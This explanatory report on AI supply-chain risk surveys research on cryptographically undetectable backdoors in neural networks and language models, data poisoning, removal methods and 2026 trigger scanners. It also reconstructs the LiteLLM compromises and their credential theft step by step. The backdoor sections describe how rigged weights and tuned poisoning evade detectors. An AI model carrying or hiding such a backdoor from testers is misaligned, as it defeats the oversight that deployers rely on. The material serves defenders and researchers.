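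A white-box tester sees everything: the weights, the design of the network, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Here the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, such as

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random once, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the gᵢ. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction built in, so that adding the key to x shifts each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To tell the rigged vectors from honest ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction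 for networks of ReLU units, a very common building block, relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

### How far the theorem reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the white-box proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. The proof compares the rigged weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution that a trained model's weights should follow.

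The lattice construction also has a weakness that the paper that introduced it did not analyse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations than the key provides. Although the backdoor is well hidden, the key therefore gives its owner no advantage over others.

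Bogdanov and colleagues fix this for a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays frozen during training. Their backdoor instead lets the attacker change any input a great deal while barely changing the model's output, which could help to slip a bad item past a filter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Hiding the backdoor requires no such assumptions. The honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

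Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that also covers some language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. But the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and the theorem requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs, which real models don't.

All these attackers control the training or the model itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that someone who only plants data has much less power. Poisoning works because the model learns the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it and the attack fails.

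Kaneko checked this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. The defender could learn the rule when the model could, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. However, the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so it is more useful to investigators after an incident than to a company deciding whether to install a model.

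### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the 2022 theorem with an analogy to handwashing, which people can do without seeing the germs on their hands.

The method builds on a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps fails at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right more than half the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

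A similar method works for a model if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the results. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker may have rigged the answer at the suspicious input, but can't have rigged the answers at most random points without making the model so inaccurate that the defender could detect it with little effort.

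The method needs no access to the weights and works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. But it loses accuracy, and in the basic version errors grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case the defender has to know something about how the true answers depend on the inputs, in mathematical terms. No one has produced such a description for the right reply to a customer's question about a return, so the method doesn't yet help the chatbot company.

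Further training is a cruder way to remove a backdoor, and it is not guaranteed to work. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers and ordinary gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Microsoft notes that Anthropic also found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in practice.

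Specialised methods do better. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a method that cut the success rate of planted backdoors from 95–99% to under 1% without information about the trigger, while the model still wrote fluently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites improved removal from training the model while disturbing its internal state. Researchers in such experiments know the trigger, so they can test whether it still works after the cleaning. The chatbot company doesn't know the trigger, so it would have to trust that the cleaning had worked.

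### The scanners of 2026

Testers can look for a backdoor by searching for a string that makes the model misbehave. This is difficult for language models because the number of possible strings is enormous and testers usually don't know what misbehaviour to look for.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that extracts the trigger from the model's own output. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 settings. Backdoored models often output memorised pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring strings and scores each on three signs of a trigger: whether the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes unusually predictable, and whether the output differs from what the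 model would otherwise write. It then adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts to test whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner needed no prior knowledge of the trigger.

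These are good results, but the tests were narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, so the 88% measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass this test about 5% of the time.

The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers that the model has memorised. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes a backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger, which would remove one of the clues that help the scanner. Poisoning may also involve no trigger,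 in which case searching for one is useless, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out.

Other detectors compare the suspect model with a clean one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. Trigger prompts scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, but only 7 for one that required two conditions together. The method ranks prompts for a person to read and doesn't give a verdict. The researchers also made detection easier by putting a few topics close to the triggers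 into the test prompts, on the grounds that any large collection would include them. When they looked for memorised poison data in a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence of it, which is a bad sign for Microsoft's approach.

Two papers from November 2026 look for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the changes and reports anything suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the changes and compares it with values from clean models. For a company that can't see the weights, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tries repeating a prompt, or feeding the model's output back to it, until the backdoor activates by chance.

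| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 (fixed sentence), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 clean models | The weights, and a fixed trigger that the model has memorised |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 clean updates | The weight changes from fine-tuning |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All 50 in one test | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction | The weight changes, and clean models to compare with |
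| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | A trigger in 0.8–2.2% of test rounds, on six models | 0–0.17% of rounds | Only the ability to query the model |

When backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of which have a backdoor. At the rates in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the reviewer would catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 220 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. The reviewer would still be useful for deciding which models an expert should examine, but not for blocking models automatically.

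The same reviewer was easy to mislead. The backdoor in that experiment replaced web addresses in the model's answers. When the instructions described this redirect as intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. A malicious publisher could try this by documenting the backdoor as a feature.

Detection rates also depend on how researchers train their test models. The two false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how the attacker plants the backdoor and found that unusually aggressive or cautious training made the backdoor harder to detect. Real attackers will choose whatever works best against the scanners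 they know about, so the detection rates in the table are probably higher than scanners would achieve in practice.

### What is impossible and what is only hard

A company can almost entirely avoid malicious code in weight files by refusing file formats that can run code. Whether it can exclude a backdoor in the weights themselves depends on who might have planted it and what the company can inspect.

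If the company rents a model and sees only its answers, it can't rule out a backdoor planted by the provider, however many questions it asks. The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Anyone who relies on signed software already makes the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the backdoor construction may be simple enough to use in practice.

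It is less clear whether a company can find every backdoor when it has the model's weights. The impossibility proofs cover only restricted kinds of network, which don't include language models as developers train them today. But no known test is guaranteed to find every backdoor in a language model. A company should assume that a skilled and malicious developer could hide one from existing scanners, and that fine-tuned copies of the model might inherit it.

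By contrast, when outsiders plant a backdoor through poisoned data, Kaneko's result means that cryptography can't protect the trigger rule once investigators have enough examples. The scanners already find many simple cases. Defenders still lack a reliable way to get the first examples, but better methods could provide one.

In principle, a customer could also stop the trainer from hiding changes by checking the training instead of the finished model. The 2022 paper discusses having the trainer prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the customer has to know which algorithm and data to ask for. The chatbot company downloads a finished model and can't demand such a proof, so its protection against a malicious developer depends largely on which developer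 it chooses.

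## Vendor controls and the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

When the chatbot company can't verify a component, it has to judge the supplier. It can send the supplier a questionnaire, ask for a certification, write duties into a contract, and limit what the supplier's software can access.

LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers compromised in March 2026 and again in October, is a hard test of these vendor controls. It keeps a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database, so an attacker who gets into that server gets all of them, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the October attack. Between the two attacks, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline, hired a security director and obtained a new audit report, which is about as much as most customers would ask of a supplier.

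### What customers can find out about a supplier

A security questionnaire is a list of questions that a supplier answers in writing, such as whether it encrypts customers' data or has had an outside audit. The answers are self-reported. LiteLLM published some of its answers in its documentation. In a copy from no later than April 2025, the answer about audits listed one certification as held and another as in progress, and an edit had just changed a third, ISO 27001, from "in progress" to "certified". A customer who had saved the page before the edit had an outdated answer and no notice of the change. If a company repeats its questionnaire once a year, the answers it relies on are six months old on average.

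There is little public research on how accurate these answers are. Completed questionnaires are usually confidential and few customers can check them, so a wrong answer tends to come out only after an incident.

Certifications add an outside examiner. SOC 2, the one American software customers request most, is technically a report by an independent accounting firm, using criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes the system being examined and chooses its own controls to meet the criteria. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether those controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility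 and reviews its own work. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

This evidence can be older than it looks. If a Type 2 report covers a calendar year, comes out two months later, and stays in use until the next one arrives, its evidence is eight to twenty months old halfway through that period of use. Auditors also work from samples. If a supplier had to revoke 200 exposed keys during the year and missed one, an auditor who checks 25 of them at random has a one-in-eight chance of checking the missed key.

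The report's reliability also depends on the auditor, whose work a customer can rarely judge. TechInformed reports that in March 2026 LiteLLM's website described the company as certified under both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had handled the certifications. According to Digital Today, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, Delve faced allegations that it had made up compliance data and used auditors who carried out only formal reviews. Its founder denied the allegations and offered every customer a free re-audit. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an investor research report, also mentions an allegation that 493 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

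None of this shows that LiteLLM's own reports were wrong. LiteLLM offered them on request to enterprise customers, and no reliable public source lists which systems or months they covered. Still, a customer who had relied on them could not tell whether the audits had been careful. LiteLLM decided to redo both certifications with one of Delve's competitors.

A notice clause in a supplier's contract requires the supplier to tell the customer about a security incident within a set period, often one to three days. It gives the customer evidence only after something has gone wrong, and the period normally starts when the supplier discovers the incident, which may be long after the attacker gets in. An audit clause lets the customer inspect the supplier's systems or send someone to do so. An audit can produce the most current evidence, on questions the customer chooses, but a small customer will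 struggle to negotiate this right or pay for an audit. Good public data on how often customers use these rights, and what they find, is as scarce as data on questionnaires.

Most of LiteLLM's users have no such contract. They install a free package under an open-source licence that disclaims all warranties, and its maintainers don't know who they are. A paying customer can negotiate compensation, but suppliers commonly cap their liability. Compensation also only changes who bears the loss and doesn't make a compromise less likely.

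Customers can limit what a supplier's software can access without the supplier's cooperation, because they decide which keys, data and network connections it gets. They can verify these limits by checking their own settings and attempting a connection that the settings should block. A gateway needs some keys to work, though, so these limits can only reduce what a thief gets.

### March: a publishing password stolen through a security scanner

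Before each release, LiteLLM ran Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses that let the attackers reach LiteLLM's users through it. Krrish Dholakia is LiteLLM's chief executive, and Ishaan Jaff (also spelled Jaffer) is its chief technology officer.

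LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a fixed version, so its build fetched the corrupted one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps, including the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Those credentials stayed valid until somebody changed them. The attackers took the PyPI credential and uploaded their own packages, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The company found no malicious code in its main branch.

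The first malicious version reached PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second followed at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both searched the victim's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second also planted a file that ran whenever Python started. A bug made the file launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, and outside researchers investigating one such crash found the malware at 11:48. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* concludes that better-written malware might have gone unnoticed. At 12:44 the attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public discussion of the incident with automated spam and closing it from maintainers' accounts they had taken over.

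An ordinary vendor review would probably have missed the cause. Trivy was a scanner used in LiteLLM's build and not part of the finished gateway, so a bill of materials for the gateway would normally omit it. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe fixed versions for build tools either. However, LiteLLM develops its gateway in public, and the instructions for its build service are in a file stored with the source code. An engineer who read that file could probably have seen that Trivy had no fixed version. LiteLLM had also not yet adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored publishing passwords with short-lived tokens, and customers could have asked about that in one line. A customer would have learned more about this supplier from an hour with the public repository than from the certificates, but few companies have enough engineers to check every package they use this way.

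### How long, and how many organisations

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree on how long the March packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a figure of about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which Dholakia and Jaff repeat. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and 1 hour 12 minutes from that report to the quarantine. The two intervals add up to a minute less than the total because of rounding.

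PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI ran the servers and carried out the quarantine. If LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes were right, the packages would have been gone by about 11:20, nearly half an hour before the researchers found the malware. In its notice, the company told anyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to assume they might be affected, because the packages weren't fully deleted until 16:00. A customer who checked only the installs from those 40 minutes could have missed most of the exposure.

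PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM was normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so between 40% and 50% of installs must have been fetching the newest version automatically. The number of organisations affected is much less certain. Automated build systems often reinstall every package each time they run, so a single company can account for hundreds of downloads in an afternoon.

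In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. The headline omits the "may", but neither figure is a count of confirmed thefts. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads, or fewer than 50 per organisation, so the first figure is plausible. The second is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count, because there were too few downloads for each pipeline to have fetched a malicious package. Some pipelines may have received it from a company's internal copy of PyPI, or the figure may include pipelines that the stolen credentials could open.

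The March compromise did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, because the image pins its package versions. Users of the hosted service were also unaffected.

### The rebuilt release pipeline

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the credentials that the attackers could have seen, and deleted about 6,000 old branches from its repository. It also hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. On 30 March it announced a new release pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

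- Tests and security scans run in isolated environments.
- Releases come from a separate repository, so that a corrupted test is further from the publishing credentials.
- PyPI releases use Trusted Publishing.
- LiteLLM signs its container images, and nobody can change a numbered image tag after publication.

Each change addresses a failure from March. A compromised scanner would no longer share an environment with the publishing step, and even if it did, there would be no long-lived PyPI password to steal. LiteLLM also launched a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and places supply chain problems in its top category.

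On the same day, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced the recertification and said that independent auditors would validate the results. In August, Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates* reported 79 security fixes in a month, 23 of which involved credentials and other sensitive data, and introduced Oliver Jensen as Director of Security. LiteLLM released the new SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* invites customers to have their security teams collect the report for vendor reviews, but does not give the audit period or the systems in scope.

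A customer who reviewed LiteLLM that week would have found that the company had suffered a serious incident, explained it publicly and fixed the causes. By then, the key that attackers used in October had been exposed for 104 days.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's final account, traces the compromise to 27 May, when someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

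The agents on this platform proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the platform needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM gave the platform an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, though it could have created a separate account with access to a few repositories. On 10 October the attacker used the leaked key to enter the platform and took that token. GitHub usually asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it treats this type of token as having already passed the two-factor check, so the attacker now had an owner's power over every LiteLLM repository.

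The attacker used it that evening to get more identities. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that automated workflows run at 22:11 and 22:12 UTC sent two senior engineers' tokens to an outside address. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Zanki's *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (2026), written for the security company Socket, described these workflows only after the malicious release had come out. The attacker also explored other internal systems, mainly looking for keys to AI models.

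On 21 October, eleven days after taking the owner's token, the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch the gateway's code from "Berri-AI", a lookalike of the company's real GitHub name, "BerriAI". LiteLLM had restricted who could approve changes to this repository, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change through. Wang describes this as the noisier approach. This all happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC.

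LiteLLM normally required one authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, which worked only from a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to ship bug fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used separate identities to leave a less suspicious record.

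Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 and the container registries at 11:46. LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed it, so checking the signature would not have alerted customers. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with registry access. The malicious version was available for about 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI and 2 hours 34 minutes as a container image.

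| Step in October | Control in place | Effect on the attacker | Could a customer's review have seen the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key published, 27 May | Staff spotted the leak and marked the keys for revocation | None, because the key stayed valid | The leak, yes; the missed revocation, no |
| Owner's token taken, 10 October | Two-factor login | None, because the token had already passed it | Only by asking which credentials the coding agents held |
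| Engineers' tokens taken, 10 October | Records of workflow runs | None, because the attacker deleted them | Hardly, since the records lasted minutes |
| Release repository altered, 21 October | Restricted approvals | Slowed the attacker and forced a more visible method | No, an owner's power to override was an internal setting |
| Release approved, 21 October | Approval by a second engineer | None, because the attacker had two identities | No, LiteLLM had loosened the rule days before |
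| Release published, 21 October | Trusted Publishing and signatures | Closed the March route, but not this one | In principle, since neither protects against a hijacked pipeline |

In its first notice, written on the day, LiteLLM said the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls". *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) repeats the phrase. LiteLLM's early notices also suggested that the token had leaked through the logs of an internal gateway, but the company later said that parts of these notices were inaccurate or incomplete. The word "independent" doesn't fit its final account very well, because one token could switch off both the restricted approvals and the release rule. These controls would therefore fail together whenever an attacker held the token. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of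 two independent controls, the chance of getting past both is one in a hundred, but the second control adds no protection against someone holding a token that defeats both.

Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is well under half of March's total, partly because the release was on PyPI for less time, but the number of downloads per minute was also lower. More users may have pinned their versions by then, although the early hour, before dawn in much of the United States, could also explain some of the lower rate. According to Microsoft, the malware again ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Thieves use such credentials to run models at the victim's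 expense. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The official container image was safe in March, and some customers who relied on it for that reason were affected in October. The attacker's October release also went out under the image tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which are meant to be moved so that they always point to a recent version. LiteLLM's rule against changing published tags could therefore protect only the numbered ones.

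### What a better review could have asked

A diligent customer might have found two of the weaknesses in October. The first was the leaked key. Overwriting a commit on GitHub doesn't necessarily remove it, and Wang's account links to the original, so a customer who ran a tool that searches public repositories for exposed keys might have found the key during the summer. The customer could not have tried the key without breaking into LiteLLM's systems, but could have emailed to ask whether it still worked. That email might have prevented the attack, since the staff already knew the key needed revoking.

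The second was the coding agents. LiteLLM publicised its work on them, and on the day the key leaked, its blog happened to carry a post about a background agent that handled part of the company's backlog. Any blog reader could have asked what the agents were allowed to do on GitHub and whose token they used. Most questionnaires predate such agents and cover employees' access, so an honest supplier can answer every question without mentioning the agents.

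General questions would have been less useful. If a customer had asked in August whether LiteLLM revokes exposed keys, an employee could have said yes in good faith, because the company had a practice of doing so and had replaced many keys in March. The practice failed in one instance. A better question is when the supplier last found an exposed key and what record shows that the key stopped working, because the supplier has to look something up before answering.

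The SOC 2 audit is harder to assess. The recertification began at the end of March and the report came out in September, so the exposed key was probably valid for part of the audit period. The auditor may have left the experimental Agent Platform out of scope, sampled other keys, or tested only whether the company had a revocation procedure. Any of these would be consistent with a competent audit. The audit could not have covered the loosened approval rule, which was a few days old on 21 October, when the report was already six weeks old. A customer would have needed a contract term requiring notice of changes to release controls, and few contracts are that detailed.

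### Notice, access and the choice of channel

A notice clause would have given customers little time, at best, to respond to the October attack. LiteLLM learned of the attack more than an hour after publication. If it had told every customer immediately, they would have had roughly three hours to replace their Amazon keys before the first reported attempt to use stolen ones. A 24-hour clause would have allowed LiteLLM to wait until the next morning. Public warnings from researchers would have reached an attentive customer sooner than a formal notice.

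The usual clause also would not have covered the leak, because it applies to incidents that affect the customer, and in May there was no sign that anyone had used the leaked key. A clause requiring notice of any exposed credential with access to source code or releases, followed by proof of revocation, would have applied if LiteLLM had recognised what the key could reach. It is uncertain whether LiteLLM would have done so, because getting from the key to the owner's token took one more step.

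LiteLLM reports that paying customers who ran its private enterprise release were unaffected in October, because the malicious version went only to the public registries. The distribution channel made them safer, and a customer can ask about that before signing a contract. But their safety was partly luck, because the attacker's token gave access to every repository the company had on GitHub.

LiteLLM has since replaced its image signing key and, in mid-November, began signing without a stored key, though that would not have stopped October's attack. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed the code with OpenAI's support, and in late November LiteLLM was preparing several weeks of fixes as a result.

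The chatbot company's own limits would have worked on the day of the attack regardless of what LiteLLM did. Suppose the company gives the gateway an Amazon account that contains nothing else and caps spending on AI models at $500 a day. A thief who steals the gateway's key to that account can run up about $500 before the company replaces the key the next day, and can't reach the order database. The cap has to block further use, because many cloud budget settings only send a warning. The limits also have to cover every machine that installs the package. Since the malware ran whenever Python started, a developer's laptop with the package installed and an administrator's cloud key on the disk would have exposed far more than the gateway.

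## How the number of suppliers changes the risk

LiteLLM is only one of the chatbot company's suppliers. Even if each of the others is unlikely to be compromised in a given year, there can be a high chance that at least one of them will be.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Let pᵢ be the chance that attackers compromise supplier i this year. The supplier then gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − pᵢ. If a compromise at one supplier makes a compromise at another neither more nor less likely, the suppliers are independent, and the chance that all n get through safely is the product of their separate chances. The chance P that at least one doesn't is therefore

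P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6% with 10 suppliers, 39.5% with 50, 63.4% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. The first few suppliers each add almost a full percentage point. The hundredth adds less than 0.4 points, because at least one of the other 99 is probably already compromised.

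When the individual chances are small, P depends almost entirely on their sum:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−Σpᵢ).

A company that halves each supplier's risk but doubles the number of suppliers barely reduces its overall risk. With 100 suppliers at 1% each, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 63.4%. With 200 at 0.5% each, it is 63.3%. Even if each of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted had only a 0.01% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 68%.

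No company knows how likely its suppliers really are to be compromised. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) lists what a customer can't fully verify when signing up with a supplier, including how well the supplier's staff resist deception, how it separates access rights, and how secure its own suppliers are. Each new supplier therefore adds both risk and uncertainty about how large that risk is.

### A worked example with two suppliers

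A compromised supplier doesn't always harm its customers. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates, for each type of attack, the probability that it succeeds against the supplier and the probability that the attacker then gets from the supplier to the company.

Their example has one company, two suppliers and four types of attack. On their figures, the first supplier has about an 81% chance of suffering at least one successful attack in the period. But an attack of any given type passes on to the company in only 6% to 11% of cases, so the chance of harm through this supplier is 0.111. For the second supplier it is 0.098. The company also has a 0.491 chance of suffering a direct attack. Together, these give

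1 − (1 − 0.491)(1 − 0.111)(1 − 0.098) = 0.592.

The two suppliers raise the company's risk from 49.1% to 59.2%. This increase of about ten points is smaller than the sum of the suppliers' chances, almost 21 points, because the company would often have suffered a direct attack anyway.

Redondo and colleagues used simulated data, and their method relies on experts' estimates because companies rarely release data on attacks. They also left out the suppliers' own suppliers. The example therefore can't show how risky real suppliers are, but it does show how a customer can lower its risk even if its suppliers do nothing. If the company halved the chance that an attack passes from a supplier to its own systems, its total risk would fall to 54.4%.

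### When suppliers fail together

Real suppliers are not independent. Without that assumption, the individual probabilities only place P within a range:

max pᵢ ≤ P ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

The probability P that at least one supplier is compromised in a given year can't be lower than the risk of the riskiest supplier. P equals that minimum if the other suppliers are compromised only in years when the riskiest one is. It reaches its maximum, the sum of all the suppliers' risks, if no two suppliers are ever compromised in the same year. For ten suppliers at 1% each, P is between 1% and 10%. For 100 such suppliers, it is between 1% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

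Shared weaknesses usually lower P, but they don't lower the average number of compromises. With 100 suppliers at 1% each, an average of one supplier a year is compromised, whether the failures are scattered or simultaneous. If years with a compromise are rarer, each must therefore affect more suppliers on average. Suppose all 100 suppliers build their software on one service, which has a 0.5% chance of a compromise that spreads to all of them, and each supplier has a further 0.5% chance of its own. Each supplier's total risk is still almost exactly 1%.

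| How the 100 suppliers fail | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance that all 100 fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63.4% | Practically zero |
| Half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared service | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

A company that could replace one bad supplier in a week may have no way to replace all of them at once.

One reason suppliers fail together is that the same people maintain many packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies of all 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages but only 39 maintainers. Through direct and indirect dependencies, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 maintainers in 2015, and just 20 accounts together could affect over half of npm. These figures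 are old, and they measure what an attacker could have reached rather than actual compromises. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) finds a similar pattern on PyPI, where the maintainers of high-impact packages often contribute to several libraries.

Suppliers also share registries and build services. Every Python package the chatbot company downloads from PyPI depends on PyPI's own security. The TanStack attack corrupted 42 packages through one build cache, so counting them as 42 independent suppliers would have given a badly wrong estimate of the risk. The malware then spread to other projects' packages, and one supplier's compromise directly caused others.

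A map of dependencies won't reveal most shared weaknesses. Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, point out that when an attacker takes over a build machine, the dependency graph stays the same because the package still depends on the same libraries. Their model adds the people, tools and steps that produced each file. A company needs this kind of information to find shared weaknesses, but an ordinary bill of materials doesn't contain it.

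### Why counting suppliers can mislead

The number of suppliers depends on whether we count packages or the accounts that maintain them. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examines 39 Python libraries and finds that they bring in 88 packages, which 128 PyPI accounts maintain. If each package has an illustrative, independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 58.7%. Applying the same 1% to each account raises the result to 72.4%. Counting accounts is better for estimating the risk from stolen passwords, while counting packages is better for coding mistakes.

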